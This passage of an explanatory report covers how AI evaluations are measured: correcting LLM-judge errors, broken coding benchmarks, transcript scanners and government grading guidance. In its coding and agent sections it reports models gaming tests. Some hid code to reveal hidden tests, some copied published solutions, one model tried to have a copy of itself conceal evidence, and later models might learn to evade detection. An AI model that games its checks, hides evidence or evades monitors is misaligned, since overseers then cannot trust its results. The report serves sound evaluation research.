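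The judges' estimates also varied widely. For one model, Qwen Coder Plus, they put the share of valid feedback anywhere from 75.2% to 97.6%, while the experts put it at 92.8%. A majority vote of all 14 was still off by up to 14.8 points, partly because 9.7% of the verdicts were missing or unreadable. Repairing many of these reduced the largest error to 4.8 points. Rejecting an item whenever at least four judges rejected it reduced the error to 2.8 points, though the researchers needed the human labels to find that four was the best threshold.

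Judges can do much better on other tasks. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against lists of ten points. It accepted 10.4% of the absent points and rejected 0.1% of those present, so it also leaned towards approval, but it caught about 90% of the omissions. Zhu built the answers from known parts, so the reference labels contain no human mistakes.

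### Correcting the reported rate

Suppose that 80% of a model's outputs are valid, and that the judge approves 96% of the valid ones and rejects 25% of the invalid ones. It then approves 0.80 × 0.96 + 0.20 × 0.75 = 91.8% of all outputs, so the measured failure rate is 8.2% when the true rate is 20%.

The judge also understates improvement. If the developer halves the failure rate from 20% to 10%, the share of outputs the judge approves rises only from 91.8% to 93.9%. For a very good model, however, the judge overstates failures. When 99% of outputs are valid, it approves 95.8%, so the failure rate it reports is about four times the true rate.

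Testers can undo this bias if they know both of the judge's error rates. Here "valid" is the positive class, so sensitivity refers to the valid outputs and specificity to the invalid ones. The reported rate is made up of valid outputs that the judge rightly approves and invalid ones that it wrongly approves:

reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms with the true rate gives:

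reported rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

and therefore:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example this is (0.918 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.25 − 1) = 0.168 / 0.21 = 0.80. In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied it to LLM judges and worked out the margin of error in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

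The correction becomes less reliable as its divisor, known as Youden's J, gets smaller. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Here it is 0.21, so the correction multiplies any sampling error in the reported rate by about 4.8. This judge could by chance report a rate of 97%, which the correction would turn into an impossible 105%.

Errors in the measured sensitivity and specificity pass through the same divisor. If the judge scores N outputs, and people separately label m₁ valid and m₀ invalid ones to measure its error rates, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately:

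[reported × (1 − reported) / N + (1 − true)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / m₀ + true² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / m₁] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

Suppose the judge scores 10,000 outputs, and people label 500 more, of which 400 are valid and 100 invalid. The corrected rate is then 80%, with a 95% margin of error of 11.2 points. If the testers used only the 500 human labels, the margin would be 3.5 points.

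Lee and colleagues calculated how accurate a judge must be for the corrected rate to beat human labels alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal and it scores an unlimited number of outputs, both must be above about 85% when half the outputs are valid, which is the most favourable case, and above about 89% when 80% are valid. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

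### Prediction-powered inference

A second method doesn't need to separate the two kinds of error. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have many machine predictions and few real measurements. The judge scores a large number of outputs, people label a small sample that the judge also scores, and the average difference between them corrects the judge's average:

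estimate = judge's average on N unlabelled outputs + average of (human label − judge's verdict) on n labelled outputs

Each label or verdict is 1 for valid and 0 for invalid. On the same 500 labelled outputs, the same judge wrongly approves 75 of the 100 invalid outputs and wrongly rejects 16 of the 400 valid ones, so the average difference (label minus verdict) is (16 − 75) / 500 = −0.118. The judge approves 91.8% of the 10,000 unlabelled outputs, so the estimated share of valid outputs is 0.918 − 0.118 = 0.80.

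The two averages come from separate samples, so their variances add up:

variance = variance of the judge's verdicts / N + variance of (human label − judge's verdict) / n

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of this variance. The first term is tiny because N is large, and the second depends on how often the judge and the human disagree. In the example, the variance is 0.075 / 10,000 + 0.168 / 500 = 0.00034, which gives a margin of 3.6 points. Using the human labels alone gives a variance of 0.16 / 500 and a margin of 3.5 points, so adding a judge this poor makes the estimate slightly less precise.

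A later version of the method, called PPI++, prevents this by giving the judge a weight, λ. In the form used by Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, it is:

estimate = human average on the labelled outputs + λ × (judge's average on the unlabelled outputs − judge's average on the labelled outputs)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original formula, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the judge's scores. The best value in the example is about 0.43. The table compares the methods for this judge and for one with the error rates Zhu measured, again with 80% valid outputs, 500 human labels and 10,000 outputs that only the judge has scored.

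| Method | Judge with 96% sensitivity, 25% specificity | Judge with 99.9% sensitivity, 89.6% specificity |
|---|---:|---:|
| Judge alone | 91.8% ± 0.5 | 82.0% ± 0.8 |
| Human labels alone | 80% ± 3.5 | 80% ± 3.5 |
| Sensitivity-specificity correction | 80% ± 11.2 | 80% ± 1.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 80% ± 3.6 | 80% ± 1.5 |
| PPI++ | 80% ± 3.3 | 80% ± 1.5 |

In the first column, the only wrong estimate has the narrowest margin of error. In the second column, prediction-powered inference with 500 human labels is as precise as using about 2,800 human labels without the judge. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI++ generally makes better use of the labels than the sensitivity-specificity correction when the judge gives yes-or-no verdicts.

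### Labels that don't represent the outputs

All these margins assume that the labelled outputs are a random sample of the outputs under test, but often they aren't. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) write in *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* that people tend to review fluent or important outputs and leave the weak ones unlabelled.

Suppose that 90% of the labelled outputs are valid, but only 80% of the outputs under test are. With the poor judge, prediction-powered inference would give an estimate of 87.9% for the outputs under test. This is in effect a weighted average of their true rate, weighted by 0.21 (the judge's J), and the labelled sample's rate, weighted by 0.79. A worse judge has a lower J, so the result depends more on who chose the labelled sample.

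The sensitivity-specificity correction still gives 80% here, because it measures the judge's accuracy on valid and invalid outputs separately and doesn't depend on how many of each the sample contains. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in simulations. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), which proposes a rival method, found the same. The correction's average bias stayed below 0.7 points when the mix of labels changed, while the rival method was off by up to 14 points.

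But the correction requires the judge to err as often on the labelled outputs as on unlabelled ones of the same kind. If the reviewers picked only blatant failures, the judge might catch 50% of those instead of 25%, and the correction would give 90.9%.

The same condition matters when testers compare two models. Measuring the judge's error rates once and using them for every model saves a lot of labelling, but the judge may miss more of one model's mistakes. Fiedler tested this on biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, where Google's Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. Its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting them with shared error rates increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points, which excluded the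 true difference.

Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false certainty but left an interval more than 100 points wide. PPI++, which also used separate labels for each model, got the direction right but put Gemma 14.9 points ahead, and its interval excluded the true difference. On mathematics questions, where the two models were practically tied, the shared correction again put Gemma clearly behind, although the judge's J did not differ reliably between the models. Fiedler therefore advises testers to publish the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, and to weaken their claims when J is low or differs between models.

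Jain and colleagues also assumed stable error rates, in a regression that jointly estimates every judge's error rates and every model's true rate. With human labels for five models, the regression's largest error on the sixth was about 1.2 points, so the assumption worked well there. Without any human labels, the largest error was 15.8 points.

### A judge that changes

Both methods also give wrong estimates if the judge changes after people have labelled the sample. Suppose an update lets the poor judge catch 35% of invalid outputs instead of 25%. The rate it reports for an unchanged model falls from 91.8% to 89.8%. A tester who still uses the old error rates would calculate a corrected rate of 70.5% and conclude that the model had become almost ten points worse. Prediction-powered inference with the old average difference would give 78%, which is less wrong because this method doesn't divide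 by J.

If the testers kept the labelled outputs, they can recalculate the new judge's errors with the same human labels.

Zhu shows that KR-20, a reliability statistic that testers sometimes hope to use in place of labels, can't establish how accurate a judge is. The statistic comes from educational testing and measures how consistently the items of a test rank the people who take it. KR-20 was almost the same for Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts (0.522) as for the error-free reference labels (0.523), although the judge had got 4.7% of the points wrong. In simulations with the same error rate, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers varied in quality.

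### Mistakes and disagreement among the labellers

Both methods treat the human label as the truth. Lee and colleagues assume the labellers agree or have a fixed procedure for settling disputes, and Jain and colleagues leave disagreement to future work. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the researchers reviewed 90 of the outside workers' labels and agreed with 95% of those labels on whether an output was harmful.

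A labelling error rate of 5% is nearly harmless when failures are common. If labellers mislabel 5% of valid outputs and 5% of invalid ones, a true rate of 80% valid becomes 77% in their labels. Both methods then converge on 77%, and more labels narrow the margin of error without correcting the estimate.

But if only 1% of outputs are invalid, the same labellers would mark 5.9% as invalid, and about five in six of those labels would be wrong. A second labeller can check every output that the first marked as invalid, which takes little time because there are few of them. If the second labeller is just as error-prone but makes independent mistakes, counting only the outputs that both mark as invalid lowers the measured rate to about 1.2%.

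A second opinion helps less when the labellers disagree about what the rubric means. For example, they may differ on whether a recipe for a dangerous substance is harmful if it wouldn't work. The labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* had to count such recipes as harmful. Each reading of the rubric gives its own failure rate, and neither formula determines which reading to use.

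## Coding and agent tests: faulty graders, cheating and log scanners

A test-based grader runs a fixed check, so it gives the same verdict every time, but whoever writes the check can make mistakes that cause it to reject correct answers or accept wrong ones. In tests of AI agents, an agent that can run commands and search the web may also find a way to pass without doing the task.

### Tests that reject correct code

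SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code as it was before the fix, and writes a change. The change must pass all of the hidden tests, which check that it fixes the bug and that the rest of the code still works.

OpenAI published the set in 2024, after three software engineers had independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems to remove those with unfair tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) still reported serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems examined (59.4%). At least six engineers had examined each problem, and a further team had rechecked every flaw they reported. In 49 problems, the tests required implementation details that the description didn't specify. In 26, they checked for functions that the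 description didn't mention, and the other seven had miscellaneous faults.

In one problem, the model must fix a tool that draws diagrams of Python code but ignores type hints, which are notes on what kind of data a variable holds. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a model that fixes the tool but gives the function another name fails with an import error. Another problem describes one fault in a mathematical function, but its tests cover three.

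The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which were those its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. Flawed tests cause failures, so they were bound to be more common in this group than in the whole benchmark. The audit shows that at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16.4%, are flawed, but gives no figure for the other 362. o3 solved those consistently, so their tests must accept at least some solutions, but they may accept bad ones too. An audit of failures is poorly suited to finding tests that are too lenient.

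If no model could pass the 82 flawed problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so less than three points would have been left to gain. But a model can pass an unfair test if the answer was in its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning included the fact that version 4.1 of the software had introduced the parameter that the tests required.

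OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each problem over 15 turns, while an LLM judge labelled how much they revealed. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some problems, and Gemini 3 Flash did so for one when given only its ID. A model could therefore score higher because it remembered more of the problems. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

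Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) presented its benchmark as a harder one, with code that models had not yet seen. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the company's recommendation of the benchmark and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

This time OpenAI screened the whole public set. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents that could run the tests and inspect the code then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the set. Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1% of the set. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the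 true share could be higher. An outside audit of every task, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15% to 24% are unsolvable, though it apparently counted only tasks with ambiguous descriptions or overly strict tests.

In some broken tasks, the tests instead check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. Engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the AI-assisted review chose it in 4.1%. The two reviews differed more on this fault than on any other. Models can also pass some of the broken tasks. A model with a pass rate of 80.3% passes about 587 tasks, but only 482 to 531 are sound, depending on which review is right, so it must have passed at least 56 broken ones through lenient tests, lucky guesses or memory.

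### Three scores for one model

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking site Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models passed tasks by copying solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code.

CAISI calls this solution contamination, where the model finds information that gives away the answer. Its other category is grader gaming, where the model exploits a gap in the scoring to get a high score without doing what the task intends. In its own logs, CAISI found that models had succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of 40 computer-security challenges, and at least 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified. Cheating at those rates barely affects a score. On Cybench, CAISI identified three cases by GPT-5 and one by o3, all using solutions published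 online.

Cheating can also make a score meaningless. METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested using the same basic agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

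METR normally counts a cheating run as a failure, but it calculated the result in two other ways as well:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

An invented example shows how the estimates can differ so much. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 20 hours, with two honest successes, two honest failures and six cheating runs. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the testers discard the cheating runs and 80% if cheating counts as success. The model's time horizon is therefore below 20 hours, exactly 20 hours or above 20 hours, respectively.

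Each way of scoring these runs rests on a different assumption about what the model would have done if it hadn't cheated. Counting them as failures assumes the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, but it may have cheated only because that was quicker. Counting them as successes assumes it could have, and discarding them assumes it would have done as well as in the remaining runs.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. The two larger ones lie far beyond the range its tasks can measure, since only five of the 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. Discarding the cheating runs also left several of the most informative long tasks with no data. The lowest figure depends on how well METR detects cheating, because missed cheating runs count as successes and honest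 successes wrongly flagged as cheating count as failures. METR also believes the wording of the task and the prompt can change how often a model cheats.

How the model compares with others depends on the treatment chosen. At 11.3 hours it is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, while at 270 hours it would be far ahead of every model METR had measured. METR based its conclusion that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art on the long-term trend and on other scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post. METR writes that it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

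METR was using LLM-based monitors to find this kind of behaviour before it had labelled examples to check them against. METR's *MALT* (2025) supplies manually reviewed transcripts in which agents cheat or deliberately underperform, along with many in which they do neither.

### Building a scanner in seven steps

The guide by Dubois and colleagues explains how to build and check a transcript scanner, using their search for refusals on Cybench as the example. They built the scanner with Inspect Scout, free software that stores transcripts, runs scanners on them and compares the results with human labels. The UK AI Security Institute developed Inspect Scout with the company Meridian Labs. The American centre CAISI contributed to the guide and advised on the software's features, according to its *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

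The first step is to write down the purpose of the analysis and the conditions of the test. Dubois and colleagues wanted to know whether they could trust the agent's Cybench scores. Each run could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) and had no time limit. The agents knew they were working on security tasks, but nobody had told them explicitly that this was an evaluation. Details like these help a reader tell whether an agent gave up or ran out of tokens.

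Next, the logs go into a database. The researchers removed empty and incomplete runs, put the fields into a common format and checked that every combination of model and test had the same number of runs. This is also the time to add information that the scanner will need. CAISI found that its scanner spotted cheating more reliably when it also received the intended solution, probably because a strange route to an answer is hard to recognise without knowing the normal one.

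The third step is to read some transcripts. The guide suggests starting with a random sample and adding runs that stopped at a limit, successes that took suspiciously few steps, and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. Reading only the beginning and end of some transcripts lets a reviewer cover more of them. Reading transcripts revealed the refusals.

The researchers then use what they learn to ask a narrower question. "Why did the agent fail?" might become "Did it fail because tools were missing?" or "Did it fail because it refused?" Each version needs signs that a scanner can look for. A simple text search is enough to find missing tools, because they produce the error message "command not found". The keyword search had proved too crude for refusals.

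In the fifth step the researchers write the scanner. Theirs gives an LLM judge the whole transcript with definitions of the four categories of refusal, and the judge fills in these fields:

| Field | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `refusal_exists` | Whether the agent refused | true |
| `type` | One of the four categories | PARTIAL_REFUSAL |
| `explanation` | The reason, with message numbers | Refused at message 3 but continued at message 7 |

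Scanners sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript, and the message numbers let a reviewer check the cited message directly. Inspect Scout requests the explanation automatically and retries if the judge's output doesn't fit the required format. The guide recommends asking for the explanation before the label, splitting long transcripts where the question allows it, and adding an "other" category for behaviour that nobody has defined yet. Dubois and colleagues ran the scanner on ten transcripts, then on ten more, correcting the prompt as they went.

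The sixth step is validation. One researcher labelled the transcripts alone, reasoning that refusal is fairly objective, and the scanner assigned the right category to 99.0% of 400 samples. That result predates a change to the scanner, in which the researchers widened their definition of indirect refusal. They tested the new version on the same labelled set, though fresh transcripts would have been a fairer test. The guide also names GPT-5 as the scanner's model but attributes the results to Claude Sonnet 4 in the next sentence, although it advises validating a scanner again whenever its model changes.

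Finally, the researchers can use the results to rerun the tasks the agent refused, compare refusals between models or test whether refusing predicts failure.

### What a pass rate can hide

Reading logs can change the conclusion of a test. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined τ-Bench Airline, a test in which an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer. The agent can look up and change bookings but must follow a written policy. The usual score, pass^5, is the chance that an agent succeeds on a task in all five attempts, averaged over the tasks. An agent that solves every task 80% of the time would score about 33%.

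The researchers began with tasks that almost every agent failed and that stronger agents failed relatively more often, which is odd if the task is fair. They wrote a rubric from what they found, had two LLM judges apply it, and checked every task by hand. Of the 50 tasks, 25 were faulty. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the airline's policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbids. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

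Removing the 25 tasks judged faulty raised the average pass^5 of 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%, which means the models had averaged only about 1.6% on those tasks. Removing any set of very hard tasks would also raise the average, so the interpretation of this result depends on whether the removed tasks were really faulty. A separate review by Amazon researchers supports most of the choices. It flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which were among the 25 removed (kappa = 0.64).

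In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes for something the policy forbids. The logs also showed that GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade, although the two models had roughly equal pass^5 scores. Thirteen tasks are too few for a precise ratio, but a difference of that size would matter to an airline choosing between them.

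Kirgis and colleagues collected similar cases from other tests. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of tasks from METR, understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results, the accepted ranges for numerical answers were too narrow, which understated Claude Opus 4.5's performance by 17%. Installing missing Python packages raised performance on a security test by 10%. Other scores overstated performance. Agents asked to research questions online found the test's dataset and copied the answers, and project maintainers would have rejected nearly half of the code changes that passed SWE-bench.

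Testers should write better tests, but even careful review can miss flaws. SWE-bench Verified was itself a corrected benchmark, with three reviews per problem, and people found its remaining flaws only when they looked at failed runs. It is reasonable to count a shortcut as a success if the employer only wants the result. But a security challenge is supposed to predict whether a model can break into a system for which nobody has published instructions, and a model that downloads the answer hasn't shown that it can.

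Kirgis and colleagues recommend first counting how often a shortcut occurs in passing and failing runs. If an agent cheats mainly in runs that it fails anyway, the cheating hardly inflates its score, though it may still matter for safety.

### What scanners miss

A third objection is that a scanner is also fallible, so somebody has to evaluate it too. Kirgis and colleagues answer that finding one behaviour in a transcript is much easier than completing a long task, though their own figures show that it still isn't easy. Measured against the manual review of τ-Bench, GPT-5 found 23 of the 25 faulty tasks but wrongly flagged 12 sound ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 24 but wrongly flagged nine. There were only 50 tasks, so people could correct all of these mistakes.

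Cases that a scanner misses are harder to correct. In *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, Santano (2026) followed the seven-step guide to build a scanner for transcripts in which a model's stated reasoning doesn't fit its answer. The scanner had an overall precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.71 on 60 labelled transcripts. Most of the inconsistent ones were made by editing real transcripts. The scanner did well when the reasoning supported a different answer from the one the model gave, but it correctly classified none of the five transcripts in which the reasoning contradicted itself.

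Five is a small number, and Santano suggests the edits may have been too subtle. The overall figures are more likely to be too high than too low, because Santano chose the scanner's model, Claude Opus 4.6, based on its results on the same 60 transcripts. Claude Haiku 4.5 had missed many of the subtler cases, and DeepSeek V4 Flash had often failed to produce a readable verdict.

A scanner also can't find what the log doesn't contain. Santano had to exclude GPT-5.4 because its logs held no reasoning under the default settings. Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied only a summary of its reasoning. It had the highest rate of inconsistency in the study, 26% on one set of multiple-choice questions, but some of that could come from steps the summary left out.

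Models may also learn to cheat less visibly. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly overt and that OpenAI had detected and reported it. The incidents OpenAI shared included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR writes that if a later model showed far less misbehaviour, it might be better behaved or it might have learned to evade detection. Transcripts from a pre-release test can't show which, and METR believes that finding out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

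### The cost of human review

Human reviewers found many of these flaws, but it took a lot of work. The two audits of coding benchmarks needed at least 828 and 1,430 reviews by experienced engineers, not counting disputes and rechecks. Those engineers mostly judged a description, a solution and a set of tests, and newer agent tests produce far more to read.

In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) describe a run in which an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 had to write a machine-learning research paper. The run produced about 13 million tokens, 89% of them from sub-agents, which are other AI agents that the main one starts and instructs. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need about 650 hours to read it all.

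Their software, Transect, builds on Inspect Scout and turns such a run into a timeline. LLM judges divide the run into phases and label the activity in each, and every label links to the part of the transcript it describes. In the example, the timeline showed that the agent had mostly done operational work and written the manuscript, and had done little sustained work on forming hypotheses. A reviewer could check this finding in far less than 650 hours.

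But the reviewer then depends on the labels to decide where to look. One of Transect's scanners classifies sub-agents by the instructions they received, which may differ from what they did. If the main agent told a sub-agent to check some statistics and the sub-agent invented them instead, the scanner would still label its work as checking. The analyst's choice of judge model, rubric or unit of text can also change the finding from the same transcript. Transect stores these settings so that others can examine them.

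It can also report how often several judges agree, but validating the labels usually still takes human experts, as Pilditch and colleagues acknowledge. Matching the sample size of the refusal scanner's validation would mean reading 400 runs as long as this one, which would take 260,000 hours, or more than a century of full-time work. Experts will therefore have to label extracts instead. An extract that shows an agent inventing a figure may leave out the agent's correction two million tokens later.

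## Government guidance for automated grading

Two linked sets of government advice can help testers decide which of these checks to carry out. The first is by CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. CAISI released *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2) as a draft in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. NIST does not appear to have published a final version. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft is mainly for technical staff who test AI systems, whether they work for developers, for organisations that use the systems or for outside testers. Following it is voluntary.

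The second is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the Network's government bodies completed it around a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. The guidance is for third-party evaluators, who test other organisations' models, often with benchmarks they didn't build. The Network often refers them to the 800-2 draft for detail. The Network's guidance isn't binding either, although the EU has separate binding rules.

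The Network limits its guidance largely to tests of what a model can do. It leaves out tests of how a model tends to behave, attempts to break its safeguards, tests of AI agents, and studies of uplift, meaning how much an AI system helps a person with a task. It also leaves out how to build new tests and interpret results. The guidance therefore doesn't cover much of the work of judges that look for harmful replies, though the same checks would suit them. The 800-2 draft does cover agents. In November 2026 the American centre, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, requested comments on a further draft, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

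### Whether to automate

The Network wants testers to define what they are measuring, and state what the definition leaves out, before they choose a test. It also wants them to separately measure each part of what they have defined. Without a definition, a pharmacy might report that its chatbot is "good at medical questions" when the test covered only drug interactions.

Testers should then decide explicitly whether a machine can grade the answers without changing what the test measures. The Network warns that automation creates "selection pressure" towards what a machine can score easily. Suppose the pharmacy's team drops every question on which the LLM judge and the pharmacists disagree, because those questions look badly written. After a few rounds, agreement is excellent, but the team has also removed the ambiguous cases in which a customer most needs careful advice. The chatbot's score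 may also rise, without anyone cheating or making an obvious mistake. The team can catch this by checking the remaining questions against a definition written in advance.

Some grading should not be automated. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2025) argues this for search-engine tests in which people decide which documents answer each query and their decisions become the answer key. If a language model wrote the key, a search engine that was better than the model at finding relevant documents would lose points wherever the two disagreed. The same problem arises whenever a judge's verdicts are treated as the correct answers for systems that may be better than the judge. For most other purposes, the Network suggests using automated tests as a baseline or a first screening, with people reviewing the results periodically.

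### Checking the grader

When testers automate grading, the Network tells them to validate the scores against human judgements on a representative sample. This guards against using a judge that grades ordinary answers well but the test's answers badly, as the safety judges did with text from adversarial attacks. The Network applies the same rule to transcript scanners.

It also suggests using several judges or rubrics, measuring agreement between raters, and applying prediction-powered inference. Only prediction-powered inference corrects for a judge's errors, and it needs human labels, so a tester with a small budget should pay for those labels first.

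The Network also advises testers to check the grader's bias and calibration, but doesn't explain how. If a grader is well calibrated, about 90 of every 100 verdicts it gives with 90% confidence are right. Calibration matters wherever testers use a confidence cut-off. If a new grader gave a confidence of 7 to evidence that the old one rated 4, CAISI's cut-off of 5 would include detections that it used to exclude, and cheating would seem to have increased.

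A comparison should use the same grader, rubric and scoring criteria for every model, because graders differ in strictness. The Network allows more flexibility in the prompts, since a prompt that suits one model may work poorly for another and hide what that model can do.

### Separate data for tuning and reporting

Testers often adjust prompts, settings or rubrics until the results look sensible. According to the Network, one of the most common and consequential mistakes is making these adjustments on the same data used to calculate the final score.

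Suppose a tester tries 20 prompts for a judge on the same 100 labelled replies. Each prompt's true accuracy is 80%, but some score higher or lower by chance. If those chance differences are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 87% on average, but it would fall back to 80% on new replies.

To avoid this, the Network suggests three separate sets: two to five items for a first look, 70–80% of the items for tuning and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. The pharmacy would then base its final score on about 250 of its 1,000 questions. With a pass rate of 90%, this would increase the margin of error from 1.9 to 3.7 points. The Network treats the percentages as a rule of thumb, because a tester with a very large set of questions needs a smaller share for tuning.

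Test questions can also leak into a model's training data. The Network recommends keeping questions or answers private where possible. The 800-2 draft recommends canary strings, according to DCOD's French-language blog post *Agents IA* (2026). These are unique sequences of characters that a test's creators add to its files so that testers can later check whether a model has seen the files.

### Records of a test

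The Network tells testers to keep full logs and the settings that produced them, because no one can work out from an average score what went wrong.

| Record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Task log | What did the tested model do? |
| Judge log | What did the judge read, and what did it answer? |
| Model version and provider | Did the model, or the service running it, change between two tests? |
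| Identifier of the exact version of the test code | Did a change in the code alter the score? |
| Prompts, model settings and scoring settings | Can somebody else repeat the test? |
| Purpose of the run | Was this a trial, a tuning run or the final test? |

Yang and colleagues couldn't tell how much debate had helped their judges without full judge logs. Two providers can run the same model and get different results, for instance if one stores the model's numbers less precisely to save money. The Network advises testers to start with a small run and compare its scores with published ones, which can reveal such a fault before they pay for the full test.

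Good records don't prevent a provider from withdrawing an automated judge. In their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other groups call for documented plans for replacing a withdrawn judge, as well as tests for discrimination.

### Accuracy on these questions and on others like them

The Network also wants results to come with a measure of uncertainty, such as a confidence interval, so that readers don't mistake a chance difference for a real one. How wide the interval should be depends on what the score is meant to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, published by NIST as AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on a fixed set of questions, and generalized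 accuracy is how well it would do on all potential questions similar to those.

Imagine two chatbots that each average 80% on 100 questions. Chatbot A always answers the same 80 correctly and always fails the other 20. Chatbot B has an 80% chance of answering any given question correctly. For n questions with k runs each, the variances are approximately:

variance of benchmark accuracy = within-question variance / (n × k)

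variance of generalized accuracy = between-question variance / n + within-question variance / (n × k)

The within-question variance comes from a model's inconsistency when it answers the same question again. The between-question variance comes from some questions being harder for it than others. Chatbot A has only the between-question kind (0.16) and chatbot B only the within-question kind (also 0.16), which gives these 95% margins of error in percentage points:

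| | Benchmark accuracy, 1 run | Benchmark accuracy, 5 runs | Generalized accuracy, 1 run | Generalized accuracy, 5 runs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chatbot A | 0 | 0 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| Chatbot B | 7.8 | 3.5 | 7.8 | 3.5 |

Running chatbot A again on the same questions would waste money, because only new questions would show how it handles what customers will ask. The usual formula for the standard error, the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of n, gives 7.8 points for either chatbot after one run. That is right for generalized accuracy but far too large for chatbot A's benchmark accuracy. There may therefore be good evidence that two models differ on a benchmark of science questions, but not enough to show that either is better at such questions in general.

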